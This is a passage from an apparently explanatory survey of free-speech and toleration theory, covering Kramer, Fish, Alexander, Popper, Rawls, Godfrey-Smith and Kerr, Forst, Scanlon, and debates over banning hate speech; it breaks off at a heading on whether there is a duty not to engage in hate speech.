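Under Kramer's principle, from *Freedom of Expression as Self-Restraint* (2021), a government may punish an act of communication only if the act is a serious wrong for some reason other than what it communicates. The principle is meant to bind every government without exception. One way to apply it is to ask whether someone could commit the same kind of wrong without communicating. A man who falsely shouts "fire" in a crowded theatre can cause a fatal stampede, and so can a man who releases a swarm of wasps there. A government may punish both for endangering the audience.

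Threats and fraud are fairly easy cases. A kidnapper who says he will shoot his captive if she leaves the room confines her as effectively as one who locks the door. A swindler who gets money by selling a useless tonic and a thief who picks a pocket both take property without the owner's valid consent. Kramer's principle therefore permits laws against deceptive selling, which were a counterexample to Scanlon's.

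Hate speech laws are partly legitimate on this principle. The state may punish someone who threatens a Muslim family, makes abusive calls to them every night or directs a mob to burn down their mosque, because it could punish the same conduct whatever the motive. But any harm done by publishing a tract arguing that Muslims are inferior comes from its message, so banning the tract violates the principle, however vile it is. Kramer therefore rejects the broader hate speech laws that many democracies have adopted. He argues that a government that silences bigots degrades itself, because it behaves as though its institutions were too weak to withstand them.

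The principle can give different results depending on how people describe the wrong. A supporter of a ban might say that the tract makes Muslims afraid to leave home, and that a gang could have the same effect by repeatedly attacking people on the street. If this broad description is allowed, the tract fails Kramer's test. But if wrongs must be described narrowly, for example as "obtaining money by a false statement", then fraud passes the test and the state may not punish it. Choosing the right description requires a judgement about what is bad about the act. Kramer can fairly reply that this is a judgement about a wrong and not about an opinion, and that legislators make the same judgement when they define theft.

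But the principle then depends on a list of wrongs that it does not supply. A believer may regard contempt for God as a very serious wrong, and a man can commit it without communicating anything to anyone, by secretly defiling a shrine. If the believer's list is used, Kramer's principle permits a law against blasphemy. Kramer would have to answer that contempt for God is not the sort of wrong that a government may punish, which is a substantive claim about the purpose of law.

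### Fish on Milton's exception

In *Areopagitica* (1644), John Milton attacked Parliament's system of licensing books, and the pamphlet became a classic defence of a free press. Near the end Milton explained that he did not mean to tolerate "popery, and open superstition", or anything impious or evil. Fish, in *There Is No Such Thing as Free Speech*, denies that this was a single exception to a general rule. Milton wanted books to be free so that people could find truth and become virtuous, and Catholicism was only the clearest example of something that he thought would defeat those aims. Fish, an American literary scholar, believes that everyone who defends free speech is in Milton's position. His argument has six steps:

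1. People value free speech for the sake of something else, such as truth, virtue or self-government.
2. Whatever that purpose is, some speech would undermine it.
3. When such speech becomes a real threat, people committed to the purpose will not tolerate it.
4. So a commitment to free speech contains exclusions from the start, and these exclusions define the freedom.
5. Nobody can identify the excluded speech from a neutral position, because people have to consult their own purposes.
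6. So every decision about which speech to protect is political, and "free speech" is the name that the winners give to the speech they favour.

Fish therefore calls free speech "a political prize". According to a review in Law & Liberty, he still called the First Amendment "a participant in the partisan battle" in a later book.

Some people reject Fish's opening premise. Sammons (2008), in *Censoring Samba*, points out that Fish exempts one justification, that speech should be free because it is speech, though he dismisses it as a tautology. In an interview, Lowe and Jonson (1998), *There is no such thing as free speech*, Fish also said that "free speech ideologues" wrongly treat an opinion delivered in a seminar, for the sake of expression alone, as the normal case. Sammons replies that people do not need a further purpose to justify play or art, and that all expressive speech is partly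 artistic. His main examples are songs by the Brazilian composer Chico Buarque, one of which Brazil's military government censored. Ryan (2001), in *Stanley Fish's Case for Speech Regulation*, also thinks Fish was wrong to reduce free speech to a means.

The artistic justification does not favour either side in politics, because a socialist can write as good a marching song as a nationalist. But it seems a weak reason to protect a dull pamphlet about tariffs, and a judge cannot use it to decide how much harm a song may do before the state can stop it. Sammons accepts that other considerations may outweigh it. In his view, a principle of free speech does not have to be absolute, only something other than a political preference. This answer to Fish is sound even if the theory about art is not, because someone who keeps promises on principle may still break one to save a life.

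*Collin v. Smith* (1978) casts doubt on Fish's claim that people will not tolerate speech that endangers their purposes. In that case, a federal appeals court upheld the right of neo-Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois, although the judges thought that civilised society should find neo-Nazism completely unacceptable. Fish called it incoherent to find a doctrine terribly dangerous and then encourage it to spread. But the judges only allowed the march. They could consistently think that neo-Nazis were dangerous and that officials with the power to choose which ideas may appear on the street were more dangerous. Schauer thought this distrust of officials was one of the better reasons for free speech, since governments have often censored out of self-interest or misplaced confidence. Someone who protects the march for this reason does not have to believe that it does any good. Their purpose is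 to limit official censorship, and neo-Nazis would threaten that too if they came close to taking power, so Fish's claim survives. But people with this purpose can tolerate a great deal of hostile speech before that happens.

Robertson's *Principle, Pragmatism, and Paralysis* (2003) defends Fish. Robertson argues that judges who appeal to neutral principles either conceal a partisan agenda they are advancing or sincerely believe in principles that do not exist, a belief that paralyses them in the face of danger. Fish wants judges to compare the risks of allowing and suppressing speech in each case, and expected them to allow it often. He wrote that "total toleration of speech makes sense only if speech is regarded as inconsequential". Robertson explains that Fish meant only that speech matters to people because it might have effects, not that every utterance has them.

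Someone can accept all this and still fear censors more than speakers. Under Fish's method, the officials whom Schauer distrusted would compare the risks, and they may do this worst when they are frightened. In the 1990s Fish judged that ignoring hate speech was riskier than regulating it, and he openly offered no guarantee that he was right. A politician who wanted to purge universities of communists could likewise offer his own judgement of the risks without a guarantee. Fish could say that the politician had misjudged the risks, but not that he had broken a rule that should have bound him whatever he believed.

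Fish is right that people draw exclusions from their purposes, but the freedom that remains need not be partisan. Courts punish perjury because they exist to settle disputes justly, and this does not favour plaintiffs over defendants. Milton's exclusion of Catholics was partisan because it silenced one side in the religious conflict that divided his country. Yet it was neutral about divorce, since Protestants could still argue for or against it, as he had been doing himself. A limit based on values can thus leave people equally free to disagree about questions it does not touch. Robertson, defending Fish, rightly stresses that nobody can tolerate every viewpoint, but a government that allows almost every viewpoint is more neutral than one that allows only its own.

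Fish's final step also conflicts with what happened in Skokie. If people call speech "free" only when it serves their agenda, it is odd that judges protected a march by people they despised. Fish could say that their agenda was to restrain officials, but then "agenda" includes the sort of principle he says does not exist. He comes close to accepting this when he describes politics as the source of principle. Sammons adds that the argument is hardly needed in most other democracies, since their courts, like Germany's, openly rank free speech among other values.

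### Alexander's impossibility argument

Larry Alexander reaches a similar conclusion without relying on claims about what drives judges. In *Is There a Right of Freedom of Expression?* (2005), he denies that there is a human right to free expression at all, although he accepts that some legal protection for speech is valuable. His reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. Almost every law affects what people say. A tax on paper, for instance, might close a small socialist weekly and leave a large newspaper unharmed.
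2. A right against all such effects would be unworkable, because officials would have to assess the value of every message lost. The right must therefore restrict the government's reasons.
3. So the right requires evaluative neutrality, which means that the government must not restrict a message because it considers the message false or harmful.
4. Every government has to act on some view of what is true and just, and must regard messages that contradict this view as mistaken and sometimes harmful.
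5. A government cannot coherently act on its view elsewhere and ignore it when dealing with speech.
6. So no government can respect the right.

The point about side effects is a good one, because anyone who thinks that the paper tax violates free speech, but that an equally costly fire regulation for printing works does not, needs some way of deciding which losses matter. A theory based on the government's reasons avoids this problem, but it leaves the socialist editor with no complaint if the tax was only meant to raise money.

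The fifth step is much weaker. Doctors often believe that a patient is making a terrible mistake by refusing an operation. They may try to change her mind, but they do not operate by force. They still hold their opinion but accept a limit on how they may act on it. A government can similarly believe that smoking kills, teach this in schools and tax cigarettes heavily, while letting someone publish a book that denies it. It has to refrain from suppressing the book, and it could do so for several reasons, including Scanlon's respect for people's judgement and Schauer's distrust of officials.

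Alexander can answer, as Raz did about neutrality, that a government which accepts those reasons has already taken a side. That is true, but the crank only needs the government to leave his book alone. Whether it does so because it respects him or because it doubts its own censors, it treats his book the same way as a rival book on the dangers of smoking.

A party that campaigns to abolish free speech rejects the value that protects its own campaign, and a government that allows this cannot regard the party's position as just another opinion. Alexander's argument is strongest in this case. But the government can believe the party is wrong without having to ban it, just as a doctor can believe a patient is wrong to refuse surgery without having to operate by force.

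### Letting the purpose set the boundary

If free speech must have a purpose, one could openly use that purpose to decide what the right covers, and nobody would need to call a law against threats an exception. Reiff (2024) takes this approach in *The liberal conception of free speech and its limits*, arguing that each right must get its scope from a single fundamental principle. Other principles may then limit the right but cannot extend it. He thinks theorists who start from their intuitions about free speech and then look for principles to fit them will end up with a collection of personal preferences.

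Reiff bases his account on republican liberty, the freedom from domination that Pettit defended. In Reiff's narrow version, a person has this liberty if others do not treat her arbitrarily. A decision is arbitrary if the person making it uses no criteria, does not adequately consider the relevant ones, relies on irrelevant ones, or treats similar people differently. A government that banned the word "when" would be acting arbitrarily. Reiff thinks people should also ask whether a law against discussing sexual orientation in schools is arbitrary, though he expects more disagreement about the answer.

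He prefers this basis to Scanlon's autonomy because people disagree about what autonomy requires. On some accounts, a person driven by a compulsion or a false ideology is not autonomous even if nobody interferes with her, which others could use to justify coercing her for the sake of her true self. The criticism has less force against Godfrey-Smith, who uses "autonomy" to mean only that others leave a person free to make up her mind.

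Reiff argues that a right that comes from freedom cannot include a right to attack other people's freedom. In his view, hate speech does this when it uses falsehoods and character assassination to subject a group to arbitrary restrictions or violence. He also excludes speech that only makes such treatment sufficiently likely, just as the law may punish a reckless driver who has hit nobody. He distinguishes between lies on the same basis. Telling a Nazi at the door that there are no Jews in the basement protects the freedom of those in hiding and takes none from the Nazi, whereas lying to the police to hide a white supremacist after a mass shooting endangers other people's freedom.

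This is more candid than pretending that the boundary has nothing to do with values, but it requires much judgement about content. To decide whether speech creates too much risk, Reiff would consider the gravity and probability of the harm, how difficult it is to reduce the risk, and the "social utility" of the activity. To estimate the social utility of a sermon, for example, an official has to judge what it says. Reiff replies that officials already draw such lines for many other risky activities, and that courts have more than a century of experience in identifying arbitrary decisions. But elected officials often have a stake in whether a particular speaker's opinions spread, while road safety officials have no such stake in a driver's opinions.

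Reiff puts hate speech outside the right's coverage, so the state needs no special justification to restrict it. If a judge wrongly classifies a harsh but honest criticism of a religion as hate speech, free speech gives the critic no further defence. The approach is safest for acts such as perjury, where people with opposing politics agree about what the right's purpose excludes. With hate speech, people who disagree about the message also disagree about whether the right covers it.

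### Several principles under one name

Some of these disagreements arise because people use "the free speech principle" to mean different things. Brown found that scholars use the phrase constantly but no two formulations are the same, and he sorts the formulations by three distinctions.

| Distinction | One kind of principle | The other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Extending or limiting | Supports protection for speech | Justifies restrictions on speech |
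| Comparative or non-comparative | Compares speech with other conduct | Considers speech alone |
| Monistic or pluralistic | Makes one consideration the only or the most important one | Allows several considerations to count |

In these terms, Schauer's requirement that the law protect speech more than other acts with equivalent consequences is comparative. Scanlon's 1972 principle is extending and non-comparative, since it excludes two kinds of harm from the justification for restricting speech, without reference to other conduct. His later balancing of interests is pluralistic. So a person can accept Schauer's principle and reject Scanlon's, and an argument that defeats one may not defeat the other. Alexander's argument about evaluative neutrality, for example, is against principles that restrict a government's reasons, and a judge who simply weighs the interests of speakers and bystanders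 does not claim that kind of neutrality.

Brown argues that monistic principles are harder to defend because their supporters have to prove that nothing else matters, or that nothing else matters as much. Someone who thinks that only harm can justify restricting speech might escape counterexamples by calling anything that gives a reason for restriction "harm". Brown rejects this move as seriously flawed. It makes the principle useless for settling disputes, because people who want to ban blasphemy and people who want to permit it can both say that they restrict only harmful speech.

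Brown also challenges the convention that people who want to limit speech need stronger arguments than people who want to protect it. In debates about hate speech laws, he considers this an arbitrary double standard, although he allows that someone might find good reasons for it. Distrust of officials seems to be one such reason, because a mistaken ban can also silence the people who would have pointed out the mistake. This distrust justifies demanding more evidence before restricting speech, but the evidence can be strong enough.

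## Tolerating the intolerant

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a society could lose its tolerance by extending it without limit to the intolerant, such as a party that campaigns to abolish free speech. He called this the paradox of tolerance. Mounk's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* traces the idea to a single footnote in chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945).

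### Popper's conditions and Rawls's answer

In the footnote, which Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration* reprints, Popper claimed that "unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance". He argued that if tolerant people will not defend their society against the intolerant, the intolerant will destroy them, and tolerance with them. This is a prediction, not a logical contradiction, because people could consistently tolerate their enemies until the enemies killed them. In a 1963 lecture, Popper recalled a story about a community in the Indian jungle that held all life holy, including tigers' lives, though the tigers "did not reciprocate".

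Popper thought it "most unwise" to suppress people who preach intolerance as long as others could answer them with arguments and public opinion kept them in check. But he wanted the tolerant to claim a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because the intolerant might refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen to arguments, and teach them to reply with "fists or pistols".

The footnote ends more harshly. Popper wrote that any movement preaching intolerance puts itself outside the law, and that incitement to intolerance and persecution should be a crime, like incitement to murder. This leaves unclear how he would have treated a preacher who calmly urges his congregation to support a law against heretics. Open Inquiry argues from his later work that he drew the line at violence. In a 1981 essay, he wrote that intolerant groups should be free to publish their theories as rational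 proposals, and that the duty to tolerate a minority ends when it begins to act violently. But he also said there that nobody need tolerate even a threat of intolerance, and that nobody should tolerate it once the threat becomes serious. Open Inquiry's reading fits most of what he wrote, although he never explained how serious a threat has to be. He did not regard the footnote as his main statement on tolerance, and in 1978 he let a publisher reprint the paragraph only if it appeared whole.

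In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls thought that an intolerant sect may not complain if others deny it equal liberty, because a person may complain only about violations of principles that he accepts himself. He did not think it followed that others may suppress the sect. A man who breaks all his promises can hardly complain when you break one to him, but you may still have done wrong. In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Rawls allowed the tolerant to restrict the sect only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger.

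Suppose a sect wants the state to close every other church. Rawls would leave it alone if it were two hundred people handing out leaflets, but would let the government restrict it if it had an armed following and was preparing to seize parliament. The sect's doctrine is the same in both cases, so for Rawls the doctrine alone is never a sufficient reason to restrict it. McKinnon (2013) is more permissive, arguing in *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal* that a liberal state of Rawls's kind should tolerate certain types of citizen even when they threaten its stability.

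### Levels of tolerance

On Godfrey-Smith's reading, both Popper and Rawls saw restrictions on the intolerant as a compromise of tolerance, even if a necessary one. He and Ben Kerr rejected this view in a 2019 paper, which they wrote around the time of the far-right demonstrations in Charlottesville, Virginia. They thought the apparent paradox came from applying a single notion of tolerance to everything, including tolerance itself, so they arranged conduct in a hierarchy.

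The base level consists of options that don't interfere with other people's choices. The main example is the choice of a sexual partner among consenting adults. Interference here means attempted coercion or constraint, such as hurting, blocking or threatening someone, or using the law or an institution's rules against them. Someone who politely argues that you have chosen the wrong partner is not interfering.

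First-order tolerance means not interfering with any of the base-level options. Second-order tolerance means not interfering with other people's decisions about whether to interfere with those options. There are also higher levels. If a friend tolerates hostility to gay people in his circle, for instance, you face a third-order choice about whether to tolerate his doing so.

Godfrey-Smith and Kerr assume that a person might interfere with any of the options at the level below, but not with all of them. In a town where people can worship only at a church or a mosque, that leaves three first-order policies: interfere with neither congregation, with the churchgoers, or with the mosque-goers. Under what Godfrey-Smith calls the "familiar liberal combination", the town adopts the first policy and interferes with anyone who adopts either of the others. Its police let both congregations pray and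 arrest a man who blocks the door of the mosque. The arrest interferes with his attempt to stop other people's prayers, not with anyone's prayers. The town is consistent because the only first-order policy it permits is the one it follows.

A combination of policies is inconsistent if someone interferes at one level with a policy he follows at the level below. Godfrey-Smith and Kerr give the example of a homophobic person who is intolerant of homophobes. He harasses gay people and also interferes with anyone who harasses them, a group that includes him.

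The three first-order policies in the town allow seven second-order ones, because a person may interfere with any selection of the three except the whole set. By the same arithmetic, there are 127 third-order policies. If the only purpose of the higher levels is to protect people's choices at the base, the town should interfere with all but one policy at each level, which means two of the three, six of the seven, and 126 of the 127. It would have to interfere even with a neighbour who sees the man blocking the door and leaves him alone. Godfrey-Smith and Kerr found that higher-level policies soon become very intolerant on this assumption, and they accept that people might reject the assumption. Most liberals would leave the neighbour alone, so they must care about something besides protecting worship.

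### Voltaire and Germaine Greer

Speech is harder to fit into the hierarchy than sex or prayer, because people usually speak to affect others. Godfrey-Smith counts speech as base-level if it leaves the listener free to choose, however persuasive it is. First-order tolerance of speech means not interfering with base-level speech.

A famous saying attributed to Voltaire, but composed by the English writer Evelyn Beatrice Hall in the early twentieth century, combines first-order tolerance with second-order intolerance. The speaker disapproves of what you say but will "defend to the death your right to say it", so he lets you speak and will interfere with anyone who tries to stop you. Without qualification, this promise also covers a man shouting threats at a rival speaker. In The Conversation's *After Charlottesville, how we define tolerance becomes a key question*, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr therefore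 restrict it to speech that does not try to prevent others from making their own choices, which includes a neo-Nazi's opinions but not his threats.

In 2015 Cardiff University invited the feminist Germaine Greer to lecture on women in political and social life. More than 3,000 people signed a petition against the lecture because of her views on transgender people. The vice-chancellor refused to withdraw the invitation, and she spoke under high security while a small group protested. The petitioners wanted the university to use its authority to stop her, so in the model's terms they were first-order intolerant. The university was first-order tolerant, and its security staff were there to interfere with anyone who tried to stop the lecture.

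Greer herself took a different position when the film-maker Louis Theroux later worried about intolerance on the left. She said it was fine if her opponents wanted to shut her up and that nobody had "a God-given right to speak", adding, "Shout away." Godfrey-Smith is unsure what she meant. She may have been second-order tolerant, meaning that she would keep speaking but would not want anyone to interfere with those who tried to stop her. He asks why she would then accept the protesters' interference with her but not somebody else's interference with the protesters, and suggests that she might have permitted both. Or she may have meant that people are entitled to speak but not to be heard, so protesters who drown out a speaker do her no wrong.

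Godfrey-Smith would protect a lecture from being drowned out, because enough interference with listening makes speaking pointless. Greer's attitude is consistent on either interpretation, but she could give up only her own protection. A student who had come to hear her would also lose the lecture, without having agreed to it.

### When speech interferes

Godfrey-Smith and Kerr admit that interference has vague borders, since various kinds of hostile speech and economic pressure fall between a threat and a respectful argument. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright considers people who respond to a racist academic paper by demanding that the university fire its author. Bright regards the demand as an ordinary exercise of free speech unless there is reason to think the university might comply. Godfrey-Smith answers that a demand from anyone with likely influence is an attempt to interfere, but that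 the same demand from someone everybody knows to be powerless may be base-level speech. The same words can therefore change levels as their speaker becomes more influential. If so, a liberal who stops all interference with base-level speech would have to stop an effective petition and protect an ineffective one, which is the opposite of what most people want from a right to petition.

Campaigns for new laws raise the same difficulty. Using the law against someone is clearly interference, so an influential speaker who urges parliament to ban a religion is apparently attempting to interfere. If so, the state may silence him long before he turns to violence. If he is only making a civil argument, his speech is base-level, and the state must leave him alone until his party starts closing places of worship, when it may be too late. Popper faced the same choice with the preacher who wants a law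 against heretics.

In other disputes, people disagree about whether anyone has interfered. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that pornography silences women by shaping how men see them so deeply that women cannot get their ideas across. A ban would be second-order protection of women's speech if she is right, but first-order intolerance if she is wrong. Godfrey-Smith accepts that his framework has room for her argument but sides with critics who say she would have to show that men fail to understand women, not merely that they think less of them. A baker who refuses to make a cake for a gay wedding does not interfere in his sense, and neither do many people who break Australia's laws against vilification, so a state that penalises them needs a justification other than stopping interference.

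The levels therefore remove only part of the paradox. Under them, a state can restrict the intolerant without contradicting itself, which improves on the slogan that tolerance means tolerating everything. But they do not settle when the tolerant may act, because that depends on which acts count as interference and how serious the interference must be.

Godfrey-Smith and Kerr say that their model identifies some contradictory combinations but does not choose a policy. A theocracy that closes the mosque and jails anyone who lets Muslims pray in secret is as consistent as the liberal town. They also recognize an objection to the liberal combination. If first-order tolerance is based on respect for free choices, then arresting the man who blocked the mosque door is a compromise after all, because he made a free choice too. Godfrey-Smith replies that his own reason for protecting speech, which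 he takes from Scanlon's 1972 principle, covers only choices about what to believe, and protesters who stop a lecture are doing more than trying to change beliefs. His reply succeeds, but it depends on a substantive value that cannot be derived from the levels of tolerance alone.

### What sets the limits of toleration

Rainer Forst, a German philosopher, thinks that toleration always needs help of this kind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, he argues that it involves reasons for objecting to a practice, reasons for accepting it anyway, and reasons for rejecting it once it goes too far. An atheist might object to prayer as superstition, accept it because people should follow their consciences, and reject it when a father beats his son for refusing to pray. The concept of toleration does not supply any of these reasons, so Forst calls it "normatively dependent". *Between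 Domination and Justice* illustrates the point with European disputes about mosques, in which toleration can be invoked both by people who would accept minarets only within a framework set by the Christian majority and by people who think that Muslims have a basic right to suitable places of worship.

Forst considers the slogan "no toleration of the intolerant" dangerous, because people's own intolerance often leads them to call a group intolerant. John Locke, one of the most influential defenders of toleration, refused it to Catholics, who he thought would not accept their proper place in civil society, and to atheists, who he thought undermined the basis of social order. Fish concluded from such cases that every limit on toleration is an arbitrary act of intolerance. Forst answers that rejecting the norm of toleration is different from refusing to tolerate that rejection. By that distinction,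 the police who arrest the man at the mosque door are not being intolerant in the way he was.

To keep this distinction from becoming another excuse for partisanship, Forst requires that binding norms rest on reasons that everyone affected could accept as a free and equal person. A majority may not ban minarets on the grounds that Christianity is the true religion, since Muslims can reasonably reject that claim. He would tolerate any practice that does not violate this requirement. His argument resembles Larmore's case for neutrality and invites the same objection, which Forst raises himself, that it takes a side. When Glen Newey accused him of assuming a level of justification above the conflicts, Forst agreed in *Toleration, power and reason* that he did, and said he saw no alternative if toleration was to have an impartial justification. This will not persuade a believer who thinks God's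 commands outrank what his neighbours could accept. Peter Balint and Chandran Kukathas disagree with Forst for a different reason, which is that they regard toleration as a value in its own right.

### Why a tolerant society keeps arguing

Some people value toleration for the relationship it makes possible. In *The difficulty of tolerance*, Scanlon describes a society whose members accept one another as equally entitled to shape its future, both through elections and through what he calls informal politics, in which people change customs by setting examples, publishing, preaching or simply living as they do. He admits that the stakes are high. He does not mind other people swimming naked, but he would not like to live where nude bathing was so normal that he felt embarrassed in a swimsuit. As a secular man, he would be very unhappy if nearly everyone became deeply religious, even if the law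 still protected him. He thinks people should accept such risks because otherwise they treat fellow citizens as rivals for territory. They may also have to treat their own children this way, who may grow up to want a different society.

Scanlon argues that a state may stop the intolerant from acting on their beliefs, because the people they would persecute have a right to protection. He thinks it may also teach tolerance in schools, since this denies nobody a place in society. He finds it harder to decide whether the intolerant should have the same opportunities to speak as everyone else. If a group says that people like him must leave the country or die, he cannot treat its view as one more opinion entitled to consideration. He concludes that the people who hold the view are entitled to a hearing as fellow citizens, but that the view itself is not.

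Rossi (2012), in *Can Tolerance Be Grounded in Equal Respect?*, argues against Scanlon that theories based on equal respect defeat themselves, because they cannot set the limits of tolerance while treating all conceptions of the good equally. Scanlon's distinction between people and their views weakens this objection, since he promises equality only to people. But if a citizen believes that unbelievers have no place in the country, a system built on equal membership will still suit his opponents better than him.

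Equal membership also does not fully determine which rights people should have. Scanlon thinks a tolerant society must protect free expression, but he thinks many different systems of rights would do this acceptably and none is ideal. Britain has an established church and state-funded religious schools, while the United States forbids most state support for religion. Scanlon does not regard the American arrangement as the only just one. Because any existing system could reasonably have been different, people can always ask to change it. He adds that accusing opponents of intolerance is an effective political tactic, which gives people further reason to ask.

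In the early 1970s, protesters demanded that American universities cancel speeches by IQ researchers such as Richard Herrnstein, arguing that the speeches would spread ideas harmful to minority children. By challenging free speech, the protesters drew in civil libertarians and the press, and won a wider hearing for their own side. The protests had seemed irrational because they also gave the researchers a much larger audience than they would otherwise have had. Scanlon thinks campus rules against hate speech worked similarly. He doubted they would do much to protect anyone, but proposing them drew attention to racism.

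Such a proposal can become what Scanlon calls a "litmus test" of respect. Once a group's representatives have demanded a ban, its members find it hard not to support them, even if they doubt the ban is reasonable. After Ayatollah Khomeini demanded a ban on Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*, many British Muslims were in this position. They felt their fellow citizens did not respect them, and Britain's blasphemy law at the time protected Christianity but not Islam. Opponents of a ban could also appeal to tolerance, because they wanted to protect a system that lets people publish offensive books.

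Scanlon has no solution to this deadlock. He advises civil libertarians like himself to ask whether society could show respect for the threatened group in a way that does less damage to the system of tolerance. In Britain, Parliament could have treated the two religions equally without banning a book by repealing the blasphemy law. But this would not have satisfied people who would have accepted only a ban as respect.

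## Hate speech and the arguments over banning it

Inciting racial or religious hatred is a crime in the United Kingdom but usually legal in the United States, unless it is likely to cause violence at once. People who argue about which country is right often talk past one another, because one of them is discussing whether bigots have a right to speak and the other whether prosecutors would abuse a ban. Howard (2019), in *Free Speech and Hate Speech*, divides the debate into three questions:

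1. Does the moral right to free speech protect hate speech?
2. If not, do people have a moral duty not to engage in it?
3. If they do, should the law enforce that duty?

If free speech protects hate speech, a ban is unjust whatever harm the speech does. If it does not, supporters of a ban must still justify it, because the state can be wrong to ban even activities that no basic right protects, such as counting blades of grass.

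Howard uses the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh's definition, under which hate speech must stigmatise a group and present its members as unwelcome and as fair targets of hostility. Expressing hatred of a massacre is therefore not hate speech.

Parekh and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron would answer the first question by balancing. They accept that free speech matters even here, but think the dignity and security of the targets can matter more. Such speech is covered but unprotected, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Howard objects that balancing leaves people with only their intuitions about how much each value weighs. He would ask instead whether the reasons for having free speech apply to hate speech at all.

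### Do the reasons for free speech apply?

Scanlon argued in 1972 that free speech exists so that adults can make up their own minds, which seems to protect even a racist tract. Howard reports three replies. First, a man who screams abuse in a stranger's face is not offering her an argument. Second, listeners are also potential victims, who could reasonably want protection from the attacks that a tract inspires. Third, some material, perhaps including violent pornography, may change people's desires without giving them reasons. Only the second reply applies to the racist tract, because the tract does offer reasons, even if they are bad.

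Other theories start from the speaker. C. Edwin Baker thought that respecting a person means letting her express her values, even hateful ones. Quong answers that a right protects only acts consistent with the ideal behind the whole system of rights, that citizens treat one another as free and equal. Howard finds this promising, but the argument is hard to limit to hate speech, because a pamphlet in favour of hereditary aristocracy also attacks the ideal of equal citizenship, and hardly anyone wants to ban it.

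Howard considers Seana Shiffrin's theory the most formidable argument for permitting hate speech. Shiffrin points out that nobody can see into another person's mind. People have to speak to let others know what they think, and often to work it out for themselves. If they couldn't speak, they could not understand one another or cooperate. Her reason for protecting a thought does not depend on what the thought is, so it applies to a racist's sincere opinion as much as to anyone else's. It gives less support to an agitator who spreads a rumour he knows to be false.

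### Dworkin's argument from legitimacy

Ronald Dworkin argued that bans on hate speech make other laws less legitimate. In *Legitimacy, hate speech, and viewpoint discrimination*, Elford (2020) writes that one of the most powerful arguments against regulating expression is that it undercuts the law's legitimacy.

Suppose parliament is debating a law against turning away Black tenants. A landlord wants to argue that Black people are inferior, but a hate speech law stops him. Parliament passes the housing law and later fines him for breaking it. Dworkin, quoted in *Free Speech* (Howard and Simpson 2026), denied that a majority may impose its will on someone who was "forbidden to raise a voice in protest or argument or objection" before the decision. On this view, the hate speech law weakens the state's claim to enforce laws that protect minorities from discrimination.

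Eric Heinze goes further and argues that a state which limits the ideas its citizens may debate is to that extent not a democracy. Howard replies that we first need to know why democracy is valuable. Someone who values it for producing just laws will welcome a ban that makes them more just. Someone who values it as a form of equal respect need not regret being unable to debate whether a minority should keep its rights, because citizens have no authority to take those rights away. In many countries a constitutional court would strike down a law that did so. Howard asks why people should be free to campaign for something that a court may rightly forbid them to enact. One possible answer is that a citizen who loses in court can still say that the judges were wrong and seek to amend the constitution, and a ban on his opinion would prevent him from doing either.

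If legitimacy is all or nothing, Dworkin's argument implies that German courts may not fine a landlord who discriminates, because Germany bans hate speech. Few people accept that conclusion. Legitimacy more plausibly comes in degrees. The landlord can still vote and argue that owners should choose their own tenants, so the ban has taken away only one of his arguments, though that argument may be his real reason for opposing the housing law. How much he loses depends on the wording of the ban. A law against urging people to attack Black tenants would restrict little of what he wants to say, while one against bringing a racial group into contempt might cover most of it.

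The landlord's tenants can also appeal to Dworkin's premise that people should have a chance to speak before a majority decision binds them, because the landlord's speech may keep them quiet.

### Speech that silences other speakers

Some theorists would restrict speech for the sake of free speech itself. Howard and Simpson call them revisionists. They describe several ways in which speech can silence people, and each needs different evidence to support it.

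The simplest way hate speech can silence its targets is through fear. In 1989 the legal scholar Mari Matsuda wrote that the targets of racist speech hold back from speaking, and Japa Pallikkathayil has more recently argued that they withdraw from public debate because they fear for their physical safety. For example, a councillor who receives threats after every speech may stop making speeches. This argument requires no new theory of free speech, since nearly everyone already accepts laws against threats.

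Hate speech may also make people less believable. If listeners have absorbed the idea that Roma are liars, a Roma witness can speak freely and still not be believed. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads people to give someone less credence than she deserves. Fricker recommends that listeners learn better habits. A legislator who wanted to prevent the injustice with a ban would have to decide how much credence each group deserves, because some damage to credibility is justified, as when journalists expose a dishonest politician.

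The most ambitious version develops MacKinnon's argument that pornography silences women. Rae Langton and Jennifer Hornsby explained how this could happen, using J. L. Austin's observation that people do things with words, such as warning, promising and refusing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To do something with words, a speaker usually needs her listeners to recognise what she is doing. A climber who shouts a warning in a language that nobody below understands has made a noise but has not warned anyone.
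2. Refusing sex is something that a woman does with words.
3. If pornography teaches men that a woman's "no" means "yes", they will not recognise her refusal.
4. She can then say the word but cannot refuse by saying it.

Langton and Hornsby call this illocutionary disablement. If it happens, pornography takes away something that only speech can provide, and a supporter of free speech has a reason to object to it. Whether it happens depends on the third step. Howard and Simpson raise the possibility that misogynistic pornography harms women more directly, by making rape seem exciting. A man affected this way understands a woman's refusal and ignores it. He commits a terrible wrong, but her words have not failed in Langton's sense, so the case for a ban would rest on preventing violence.

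Both sides appeal to the same content-free value, that everyone should be equally free to speak. Opponents of a ban say that a ban breaches this value, because the landlord may not express his opinion on race while his critics may express theirs. Revisionists say that hate speech breaches it, because the landlord can speak without fear while his tenants cannot. They disagree about what it takes to be free to speak. Opponents think it is enough that the state does not punish anyone for an opinion. Revisionists also want people to be able to speak in practice and to be taken seriously.

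The revisionist interpretation resembles neutrality of effect, and no government could make every citizen equally persuasive. But a revisionist can ask the state to remove just one obstacle, other people's hatred.

Governments have found this argument useful. When Germany required social networks to delete illegal posts, its justice minister, Heiko Maas, presented the measure as a defence of free speech. Eurozine's *No freedom to hate* reports that he said online defamation and threats were silencing people. The claim may well have been true, but a dictator could say the same about newspapers that criticise his supporters. Howard and Simpson recall Isaiah Berlin's warning against restricting liberty in the name of some better liberty, and they treat the risk of abuse as an objection to revisionism.

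### Is there a duty not to engage in hate speech?

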